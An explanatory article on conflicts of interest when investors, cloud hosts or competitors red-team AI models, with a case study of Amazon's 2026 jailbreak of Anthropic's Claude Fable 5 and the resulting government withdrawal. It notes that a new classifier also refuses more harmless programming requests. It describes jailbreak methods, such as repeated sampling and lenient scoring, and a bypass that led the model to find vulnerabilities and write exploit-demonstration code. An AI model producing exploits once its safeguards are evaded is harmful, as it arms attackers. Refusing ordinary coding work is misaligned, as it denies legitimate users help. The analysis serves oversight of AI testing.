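# Conflicts of interest in AI red-teaming by investors, cloud hosts and competitors

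## How a financial tie can bias a security test

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Armies and computer-security firms did this long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. To red-team a large AI model, a tester usually converses with it, typing requests it ought to refuse and rewording them until it complies. A wording that gets past the model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. The safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that the developer (the company that trained the model) uses to try to keep it from helping with harmful acts such as a cyberattack or making a chemical weapon.

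Developers red-team their own models and also bring in outsiders, partly because few people are convinced by a company's tests of its own work. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives "reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest" as one reason to invite independent experts. But some of the firms best equipped to attack a model own shares in its developer, rent it computers, sell its products or compete with it. Each of these ties gives the tester a stake in what the test finds. Company auditors in the United States have long had rules about such ties. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out, the Securities and Exchange Commission defines which financial, employment and business relationships impair an auditor's independence. Similar rules for testers of AI models are only starting to appear.

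### What the tester decides

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and watched three public red-teaming events. They describe most exercises as four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, then analyse the evidence to fix the model and test later ones. The tester, or whoever commissions the test, makes a judgement at almost every point.

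At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, internal teams generally make the first choice of what to attack because they know the model best, and outsiders then broaden or refine it. The company put natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour near the top for the language model GPT-4, but was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The version tested matters too, since two honest testers with different versions could reach opposite conclusions. An early copy without safeguards shows what the model can do at its worst, but customers will never use that copy. The finished product has all its defences, but by then the public already has it.

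The tester's effort is harder for a reader to see, and it can change the result completely. A language model can answer the same request differently each time. If a forbidden request succeeds on average once in a hundred tries, a tester who asks once will almost certainly record a refusal, while one who asks 392 times has a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98).

The odd number comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, took apart. An earlier team had announced that its jailbreak method beat a competing one on Llama 2, an old model from Meta, by 89% to 31%. It had given its own method 392 chances per request and the competing method one. Chouldechova's group then took 160 requests from another study and put each to a smaller Llama 2 model fifty times, with no jailbreak at all, at a setting that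 makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for a single try. The settings and the scoring differed somewhat, so the gap isn't exact, but it is enormous, and nobody had invented a cleverer attack. (All six authors worked at Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI and rents it computers. The arithmetic holds regardless of who did it.)

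The result also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. Ten of those 160 requests supposedly broke OpenAI's ban on political uses, but Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear violation among them. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A tester who scores all ten as failures will report a much higher number than one who reads the policy strictly. The scoring tool adds its own error. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and an automatic judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes more false alarms on one model and misses more successful attacks on the other.

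Some behaviour fits no existing rule. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, which can speak aloud, the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. This could be classed as a fraud risk or a product defect. Ahmad and colleagues describe sorting such cases as a key challenge after a red-teaming campaign ends. Staff must decide whether an existing policy covers the example and, if none does, whether to write one.

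Finally, the tester has to decide whom to tell and what to publish. The developer needs to know first so that it can repair the fault, and governments and customers may also have a claim to know. Publishing a working jailbreak in full can help criminals use it. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it can also serve as an excuse for a tester who would rather stay quiet. Often the tester doesn't make the final decision. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that the leading developers largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it.

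A financial tie can bias a security test even when the tester is honest. Kalkar and colleagues draw on forensic science, where laboratories had to build protections against bias because examiners' skill and good intentions did not prevent it. A preference can unconsciously affect what experts notice, which leads they follow up and how they word the result. In red-teaming, a tester with such a preference might stop early instead of trying one more variation of an attack.

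### Investor, cloud host, competitor

An investor holds shares in the developer or a claim on its profits, so it loses money if a report discredits the model, especially just before a launch or a sale of shares. It loses more if a flaw that nobody caught lets someone carry out a serious attack, because the developer may then face lawsuits, a forced withdrawal of the model and a collapse in its own value. The investor therefore has a reason to search hard for flaws, but also a reason to say little about what it finds, or to tell only the developer. Its red team may do excellent work that the public never sees, and if the team publishes nothing, outsiders can infer very little about how well it searched.

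A cloud host rents computing power to the developer, sells access to its models, or both. A popular model brings in revenue for as long as it stays on sale, and a public warning puts that revenue at risk. The host also answers to its own customers. A bank that runs a model through the host's service will call the host when the model leaks data, no matter who trained it, so the host has a strong interest in learning about flaws and getting them fixed before its customers find them. It has less interest in safeguards so strict that customers can't get their work done. These interests also depend on timing, because admitting a flaw harms the host less before the model goes on sale than after thousands of firms have built products on it.

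A competitor can have financial reasons both to exaggerate a rival's failures and to keep them quiet. Customers who lose faith in the rival's model may buy the competitor's instead, which gives the competitor reason to search hard for flaws, count borderline answers as failures and publish the results. But an alarming result can also lead legislators to write new rules that would bind both companies. The competitor's own model may share the weakness, in which case publishing invites others to check. A large company already under regulatory scrutiny may decide that it is better off telling the rival privately.

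### What the partnership contracts allow

The contracts behind these incentives are mostly secret. The best public view of them is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. In January 2024 the FTC used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order five firms to hand over agreements and internal documents. The report covers three partnerships. At the time of the report, publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. Those sums are out of date, but the types of rights that staff found still matter.

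Each cloud company held equity in its partner and certain rights to a share of its revenue. Press reports described Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic as non-voting, but the cloud companies could influence their partners in other ways. At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's leaders to consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for over three years.

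The developers, in turn, promised to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. Anthropic's publicly reported commitment to Amazon was at least $4 billion. One cloud company reasoned in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it in-house. Such an investor has less to lose from a damaging test than the size of its investment suggests.

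For a security test, access rights matter most. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, with rights to test or commercialise it in certain cases. At least one let the companies exchange staff, who could spend most of their time working inside the other company. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends. At least one contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud.

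The partners in these deals are also competitors. The FTC noted in its announcement of the report that all three cloud partners also develop AI models. Staff found that at least one of them planned to train its models on the output of its partner's models, and that another document described the partnership as a "bridge" until the company had a competitive model. A security test also gives such a company a close look at a competitor's best work.

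At some of these companies, the people who attack models may well have nothing to do with the people who buy shares, but there is reason not to take this on trust. At least one cloud company had publicly claimed that its investment and its cloud contract were separate matters handled by separate teams, yet FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked. This evidence concerns dealmakers, not security researchers, so it proves nothing about any particular test.

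The report is limited as evidence. Staff anonymised or blacked out much of the detail to protect trade secrets, which is why many findings begin with "at least one", and terms differed between deals. The study was about competition, and the right to test a model that it describes may not include a right to attack the model and publish the results. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report because it shed light on how the partnerships work. He dissented from its fifth section, on possible future effects, which he considered speculation from a quick study of three deals. He did not object to the fourth section, which contains the contract terms.

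### Why use an interested tester at all

The rights that create the conflict also make these companies useful as testers. Kalkar and colleagues describe outside evaluators as short of money, capacity and information, and developers have given some of them very little time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing that access or receiving legal threats. An investor with a contract worth billions is in a much better position to insist on access and enough time to test.

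Skilled testers are also scarce, and a team with no connection to the industry might lack the necessary expertise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore treats disclosing and managing conflicts as especially important. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that the lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company and that everyone else on the team disclose their holdings.

A cloud host also has the computing power for large tests. To check one published claim about jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 requests to each of two small models, 49 times under each of 49 settings, which produced about 240,000 answers per model. Doing the same with a large current model is expensive, but a cloud host owns the machines. It can see how customers use a model, which helps it test the uses people depend on as well as those a researcher imagines.

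Early access to a model may be the most valuable thing a tester can have, because a flaw found before launch harms nobody. But Ahmad and colleagues list "picking early winners" among the risks of their own programme, because red-teamers often have research interests or other stakes, and seeing a model first can give them an unfair lead in research or business. A tester may thus acquire a stake through the test itself, apart from any fee.

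### How much a report should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the effect of a tie easier to see. The chance that a model has a flaw, given an adverse report, is

P(flaw | report) = P(report | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ P(report).

In this hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, so a model has a 20% chance of being flawed before any test. A neutral tester reports a flaw in 80% of the flawed models and, by mistake, in 10% of the sound ones, which makes 160 correct reports and 80 false ones. Of the 240 models reported as flawed, 67% really are. The tester passes the other 760, of which 40, or 5%, have a flaw it missed.

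If a competitor runs the test instead, it catches 90% of flaws because it tries harder, but it also wrongly flags half of the sound models because it counts trivial faults as serious. If an investor runs the test, it reports only 40% of real flaws, but it reports a nonexistent flaw only 2% of the time.

| Tester | Reports a real flaw | Reports a flaw in a sound model | Chance of a flaw after an adverse report | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
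|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Competitor | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Investor | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |

The investor stays silent about six flaws in ten, which makes it the worst of the three at warning the public. Its warning is the most credible, however, because it so rarely gives one without cause. Its clean report is weak evidence because it leaves so many flaws unreported: the chance of a flaw falls only from 20% to 13%. The reverse is true of the competitor. Its warning raises the chance only to 31%, but its clean report is as strong as a neutral tester's, because it badly wanted to find something. The same tie strengthens one finding and weakens the opposite one, so an interested tester's credibility depends on what it reported.

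Evidence can change these rates, but it is easier to provide for a reported flaw than for a clean result. If the competitor publishes the exact attack and others can run it, it can no longer raise false alarms half the time. If its false-alarm rate fell to 5%, its adverse report would raise the chance of a flaw to 82%, close to the figure for an adverse report from the investor. People could still dispute how serious the flaw is, but not whether the attack works. A clean report is harder to check. Another team can repeat the search and also find nothing, which helps, but both teams may have failed to try the right attack.

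All this assumes that the reader knows which way the tester leans, but many of the companies in question have more than one tie. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* (2023) describes Amazon as a minority investor in Anthropic, its primary cloud provider and a seller of its Claude models through a service called Bedrock. Amazon also builds models that compete with Claude. A tester with such ties has no obvious direction of bias. Suppose, again only for illustration, that it is equally likely to behave like the investor or the competitor in the table, and nobody outside can tell which. On average, it then reports 65% of real flaws and raises a false alarm over 26% of sound models. An adverse report raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 38%, compared with 67% for a neutral tester, and a clean report lowers it to 11% instead of 5%. Opposite ties therefore don't make the tester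 neutral, and a reader who can't tell which one prevailed has to discount both good and bad results.

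## Amazon's test of Claude Fable 5 as investor, cloud host and competitor

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public days earlier. Amazon had by then invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon reported this bypass to Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US government. By the end of the week, Anthropic had withdrawn the model worldwide. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic.

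### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the time of the FTC's report on cloud partnerships. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, tied to commercial milestones. Anthropic (2026) announced on April 20 that it had in turn committed to spend over $100 billion in ten years on technology from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. That is nearly eight times the $13 billion Amazon had invested. The two companies' engineers were already in touch almost daily about the design of Amazon's AI chips.

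The stake was worth far more than Amazon had paid for it. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. A November 2026 filing for Anthropic's planned public share sale put Amazon's holding after the sale at 14.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. That holding was worth $135 billion to $150 billion at the offered price. If Amazon converted all the notes through which it had lent Anthropic money, it would own 23.8%. The percentage may have been different in June, but on the November figures each 1% fall in Anthropic's value would reduce the value of the 14.7% holding by about $1.4 billion.

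Amazon also earns money each time a customer uses Claude through Bedrock. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Reuters calculated that the cloud platforms kept about 16 cents of every dollar. In the draft prospectus Reuters saw, Anthropic warned that relying on so few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest". Its stated concern there was access to computing power, not security testing.

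Reuters also called both cloud companies direct rivals of Anthropic in AI. Amazon makes a family of models called Nova. Nova's safety team worked with an outside firm, Chatterbox Labs, to test how well the models resist jailbreaks, according to Red Hat, the software company that has since absorbed Chatterbox. Amazon's safety framework for its most advanced models commits it to using both in-house red-teamers and outside specialists, so the company should have staff who also know how to attack a competitor's models.

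The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the United Kingdom, looked at whether all this gave Amazon a measure of control. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) is sometimes useful for its list of Amazon's rights, but its decision is easy to misread. Those rights included consulting with and advising Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and raising concerns with the company about them. The published text omits the details at the companies' request.

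The CMA has jurisdiction over a deal like this one only if the buyer has gained at least "material influence" over the other company and the deal is large enough. In 2024, a deal was large enough if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or the two firms together accounted for at least 25% of the UK supply of some product or service. The CMA found that the partnership met neither size test, so it closed the case in September 2024 without deciding whether Amazon had material influence. Amazon had consistently denied having it. The CMA wrote that rights to consult and advise could, in principle, contribute to a finding of influence.

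The decision therefore does not settle whether Anthropic is independent of Amazon, and its figures are out of date. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. If 1% of that came from British customers, it would put the company over both the £70 million threshold and the £100 million threshold that replaced it in January 2025.

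### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic had been wary of the underlying technology for months. In April, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave 12 companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The companies were meant to repair their own systems before hackers got hold of anything similar. About 40 more US software companies joined later.

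On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two new versions of one underlying model. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to everyone. AWS offered Fable 5 to customers through Bedrock.

Amazon's researchers then found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On Thursday, June 11, Jassy told White House officials about the finding and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because officials feared that attacks using it could damage the financial system.

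The next day, government officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department controls exports. It required Anthropic to get approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. President Trump had approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

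Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its older models remained available.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. Meanwhile, the company trained a new classifier to stop the technique in Amazon's report. A classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks dangerous requests or answers. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives the same dates.

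Amazon's report was probably not the only reason for the order. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us*, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls about two weeks before the launch, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic did not need the threat to cut off the organisation, a telecommunications company. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable came out.

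*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also cites a person familiar with the matter, who said officials imposed the controls partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Some accounts say the group used the jailbreak that Amazon found, but Albergotti's article, as updated on June 13, mentions only access to Mythos. The severity of the government's response is therefore a poor guide to how serious Amazon's discovery was.

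### How the government and Anthropic found out

Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the disclosure was nearly accidental. They said Jassy brought up the vulnerability during a prescheduled call with White House officials about an unrelated topic. The officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent, which he did the same day.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* gives a more deliberate version, citing sources who said that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to share a report showing that it could reach parts of Mythos that posed a threat to national security. Both accounts may be accurate, since Amazon could have sent the report after Jassy's first conversation. But they suggest very different intentions, and the gentler account comes from people close to Amazon. Even they say that Jassy told a cabinet secretary about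 the flaw, which was a decision, however casually the subject first came up.

It's less clear how much warning Anthropic had. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly" notified it and place this before Jassy's call, but they give no day or hour. Anthropic had seen a report by Friday evening, because it said so in its statement. It said only that it *believed* this report was the basis for the order. In its longer account at the end of June, Anthropic described the government becoming aware of Amazon's report but didn't say when Anthropic itself first saw it.

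The timing of Amazon's alert to Anthropic matters because security researchers customarily tell a product's maker about a flaw and allow it time to fix it before telling others. Jassy spoke with Bessent only two days after Fable 5's release, so Anthropic can't have had long. Going to the government looks like a reasonable next step if Amazon alerted Anthropic on Wednesday and got a dismissive answer. But if the alert came an hour before Jassy's call, Anthropic never had a real chance to act first. Amazon could settle this by publishing the time of its alert, but its spokesperson has said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of such discussions.

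### Why Amazon was testing the model

Nolan (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the test on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Politico, which Nolan cites, quoted an unnamed source familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

This is hard to reconcile with the account of a chance remark. If officials had already asked Amazon what it thought of Fable 5, Jassy was answering a question when he mentioned the flaw. The source might instead have meant that officials asked for more after Jassy raised the subject. The two accounts would then be consistent, but the request wouldn't explain why Amazon ran the test. Amazon's public statement about governments seeking its counsel fits either reading.

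There are also ordinary explanations for the test. Amazon was selling the model, so it had a reason to examine it. It also belonged to Project Glasswing, whose members, according to a later AWS post, had been working with Anthropic on safeguards for this class of models. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. It didn't name the private organisations, but if Amazon was one of them, its researchers may simply have been continuing that work.

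### The other companies that called

Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. GeekWire counts Amazon among the five, apparently by mistake. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, responded by calling a meeting of top White House officials.

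We don't know who these companies were or what they said. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* cites a source who told Reuters that Jassy was among several technology leaders who had raised concerns about security risks in Anthropic's models, but this describes the calls only in general terms. The callers may have tested Fable 5 themselves and found separate problems. They may just as well have heard about Amazon's result and called to say that it worried them, or been competitors who saw a chance to gain an advantage.

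Amazon's financial ties would hardly matter if five independent tests had reached the same conclusion. But five calls about a single report would add no technical evidence, however alarming they sounded to the officials who took them. Without names or findings, a reader should give them no weight as evidence.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, gave the government's side on X. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei refused. Sacks had often attacked Anthropic before, but other officials gave similar accounts. One told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull Fable 5. A source familiar with the administration's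 thinking said Anthropic's opening position was that the problem wasn't real and that it would do nothing.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. Another said that the 1 p.m. call came with no details of the supposed threat, and Herrera and Nolan's source said that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable a security matter. That conflicts with the official's account of hours of talks that morning, unless the talks were so vague that Anthropic did not see what was at stake.

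Part of the dispute comes from conflating a request to withdraw the model with a request to fix the flaw. Anthropic clearly declined to withdraw the model before the order came. In its statement that night, it argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Whether it also refused to fix the flaw is disputed, and the 90-minute deadline makes this hard to judge. The eventual fix required training a new classifier, which Anthropic described more than two weeks later. Within 90 minutes, it could probably have done little except switch the model off. An official who wanted the danger removed that afternoon may well have taken a promise to fix it later as a refusal.

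The two sides also disagree about what happened before the launch. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved releasing Fable 5. A source close to the company said only that Anthropic notified the government several times and heard no objection. An administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic did know this, and had said publicly at the launch that it did not expect any model to resist every jailbreak.

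### Amazon's possible motives

The researchers who tested Fable 5 may have had different motives from Jassy, the chief executive who called Washington. There is slightly more evidence about his motives than about those of the researchers, who could have been doing routine work.

The explanation most favorable to Amazon is that it acted out of public duty. According to sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other laboratories. Someone trying to damage Anthropic would have had little reason to add that, although the sources may reflect Amazon's side. After the order, Amazon stepped back from the negotiations between Anthropic and the government and did not publicly argue against the model.

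But Amazon was also selling Fable 5, and neither Fortune nor Axios reports that it stopped between finding the flaw and the government's order. One might expect a cloud host convinced that the model was an immediate danger to remove it from its own service first, if its contract allowed that. Amazon also had a private way to complain, if the rights the CMA listed in 2024 were still in force and covered security. It did tell Anthropic privately, but it also took the matter further.

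Protecting its customers is at least as plausible a motive. When AWS ran an earlier version of the model, Mythos Preview, on critical code that already underwent continuous security reviews, it still found places to strengthen the code. A hostile user with the same capability might find them too. Thousands of companies and government agencies run systems on AWS, so Amazon would have to deal with the consequences of an attack whether or not the attacker had rented Claude from Amazon.

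This motive is hard to separate from public duty, because a successful attack on AWS would harm the public and Amazon's customers as well as Amazon's profits. The shutdown also took Fable 5 away from the customers Jassy was supposedly protecting, which he may not have foreseen. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected export controls, but they thought he almost certainly knew how strained relations were between Anthropic and the administration.

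Commercial rivalry is the least supported explanation, though it is the first one an outsider is likely to think of. Fable's disappearance could have sent some customers to Amazon's competing Nova models, but they could as easily have gone to OpenAI or Google, or stayed with Anthropic's older models, which never went offline. Amazon would have shared any gain with every other competitor while bearing a large part of the loss itself. On the November figures, a 1% drop in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon about four times what Anthropic paid all the cloud platforms in distribution fees in 2025. Anthropic had also confidentially filed to go public, which made June a particularly bad time for its investors to start a scandal.

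None of this rules out rivalry as a motive. Executives sometimes act against their company's financial interest, and a large firm may want to weaken a partner it has come to depend on. But no source quoted in these accounts offers evidence that Jassy acted to help Nova or to please an administration already hostile to Anthropic, so both motives are conjecture. The evidence for the other two motives, public duty and customer protection, is mainly Amazon's word and circumstances that make them likely.

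The balance of Amazon's financial interests affects how credible its warning is. Amazon told the government despite an investor's usual reasons for silence, which suggests that somebody senior took the finding seriously. Whether the finding was in fact serious is a technical question that can't be settled by Amazon's sincerity, and Amazon never published the report.

### Amazon helps repair the model and vouches for it

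The technical work continued while the executives argued. Anthropic says it spent the two weeks after the shutdown reviewing the report with the government and partners including Amazon. By Anthropic's own measurement, the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Amazon also joined Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and others in drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity.

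Amazon then endorsed the result in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, which AWS published the day before Fable 5 was due back on Bedrock. Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote that the company's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve the model's protections. She said AWS believed the latest safeguards further reduced the risk of misuse and did not give adversaries significant new capabilities.

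This is much weaker evidence than the original warning. In June Amazon reported a flaw in a product it profited from, whereas this time it announced that the product was safe and would be on sale the next day. Herzog's post opens by praising the security of AWS and Bedrock, and it doesn't include test results, the number of attempted attacks or a description of what the Red Team did. The team was also judging a repair it had helped to make. Auditors call this a self-review threat, because people tend to miss faults in their own work and have a reason not to look for them. Herzog may be right about the new safeguards, but readers can't tell from her post.

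The arrangement still had an advantage, because the researchers who broke the old safeguards knew exactly how they had done it and could tell Anthropic whether the new ones stopped them. A team with no part in the original attack would have had to learn it first. Amazon's testers were therefore about the best available for confirming that one particular vulnerability was fixed, but someone else needed to examine the broader claim that the model gives adversaries no significant new capability.

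Amazon's role in policing the model grew on September 1, when AWS began selling its successor, Claude Fable 5.1 (AWS, 2026). Anthropic classes Fable 5.1 as a Covered Model, so extra rules on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever customers use it. To use it on Bedrock, a customer normally has to switch on the aws_review setting. AWS then keeps the customer's prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days, and Amazon staff may read them to check for misuse. The data stays with AWS, and customers need not share it with Anthropic, according to AWS's launch post.

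These reviewers can see how people actually try to misuse a model, which a red team has to imagine. That could make Amazon a considerably better tester, but it also lets Amazon's staff read what customers ask of a competitor's best model. AWS says it keeps the material for safety review, and there is no evidence that anyone has used it for another purpose. The arrangement also keeps customers' data from Anthropic, which makes Anthropic more dependent on Amazon to tell it about new jailbreaks on Bedrock. The launch post includes no rule on what Amazon must pass on or how quickly.

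Some customers can avoid the review. AWS and Anthropic built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets eligible companies use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 internally until December 31, 2026, without AWS keeping any of their data. AWS planned to let these companies store prompts and answers in their own accounts, under their own encryption keys, later in the year. Software would do the safety checks, and no one at Amazon would read the prompts or answers.

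## Checking Amazon's findings while its report stayed private

Amazon does not appear to have published its report on Fable 5, in June 2026 or since. It shared the report with the government. Anthropic also had the report and showed it to at least one outside expert. Everyone else has to rely on what those readers have said about it. Those readers broadly agree on what Amazon's researchers did but disagree about what the model produced and whether it was dangerous.

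### Who has checked the finding

The outside expert was Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked what she thought. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She thought the model had done ordinary defensive work and didn't consider the result a guardrail bypass.

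Moussouris is well qualified to judge. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and set up bug-bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, at Microsoft and the Pentagon. But Anthropic chose her and controlled her access, and her post doesn't mention whether it paid her. She had also spent years getting defensive work exempted from an international agreement on export controls, so she was likely to dislike such controls on a security tool. However, her wording suggests that Anthropic sent her the report before anyone expected export controls. She also called the Commerce Department's order misguided even though she sits on one of its advisory committees. The main limit on her evidence is that she describes reading the report, not repeating the tests.

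Anthropic reproduced Amazon's findings. It says that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also says every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration that Fable 5 had written, and it names eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is the most informative check anyone has described, but Anthropic, which ran it, had just lost its best product to a government order and badly needed this result. Anthropic doesn't say how many tries each model had, so "could produce" might mean every time or once in fifty attempts. It also doesn't say how much help the models got, and a model pointed to the right file has a much easier job than one that must search for the flaw.

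The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined both the original and the repaired versions of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't own shares in Anthropic or rent it computers, but it belongs to the department that imposed the controls. Praise for the original safeguards makes the department's order look excessive, so the verdict is fairly credible if CAISI reached it. But the only public source for the verdict is Anthropic, which gives no figures. The verdict also came as the department was lifting the controls and had its own reason to call the matter closed. Anthropic doesn't say whether CAISI tried to reproduce Amazon's result.

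The most visible challenge to the government came from people who had not seen the report. On June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls because, they argued, other leading models had the same capability. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories that evening, including people from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later reported more than 120.

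Moussouris signed too, and wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so the letter's 120 signatures represent at most one check of Amazon's finding. The other signatories had to rely on Anthropic's public statement, Moussouris or press reports for what the paper contained. Many of them also use these models at work and wanted them back, and Moussouris thought they would have opposed the controls whatever the paper said. Their experience is still useful evidence of how much defenders lose when a model refuses this kind of task.

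### Did Fable 5 test patches or write an exploit?

Moussouris describes a fairly tame result. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. After several steps, some done by hand, she says they had only scripts that tested whether patches worked. The open letter's signatories likewise wrote that the bypass had enabled only secure code review, according to SC Media.

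Although Anthropic had more reason than anyone to play the finding down, its account is the source for the exploit demonstration, which Moussouris's post leaves out. Stamos also told Axios that the White House seemed to have been alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", meaning code that shows a flaw can be exploited.

The two descriptions may refer to the same piece of code. To test a security patch properly, a programmer runs code that triggers the flaw in the old version and checks that it no longer works in the new one. The same code demonstrates how to attack the old version. It might only crash the program, though, without giving an intruder control of the machine. No one who has read the report has said publicly whether Fable 5's code could only cause a crash or could also give an intruder control.

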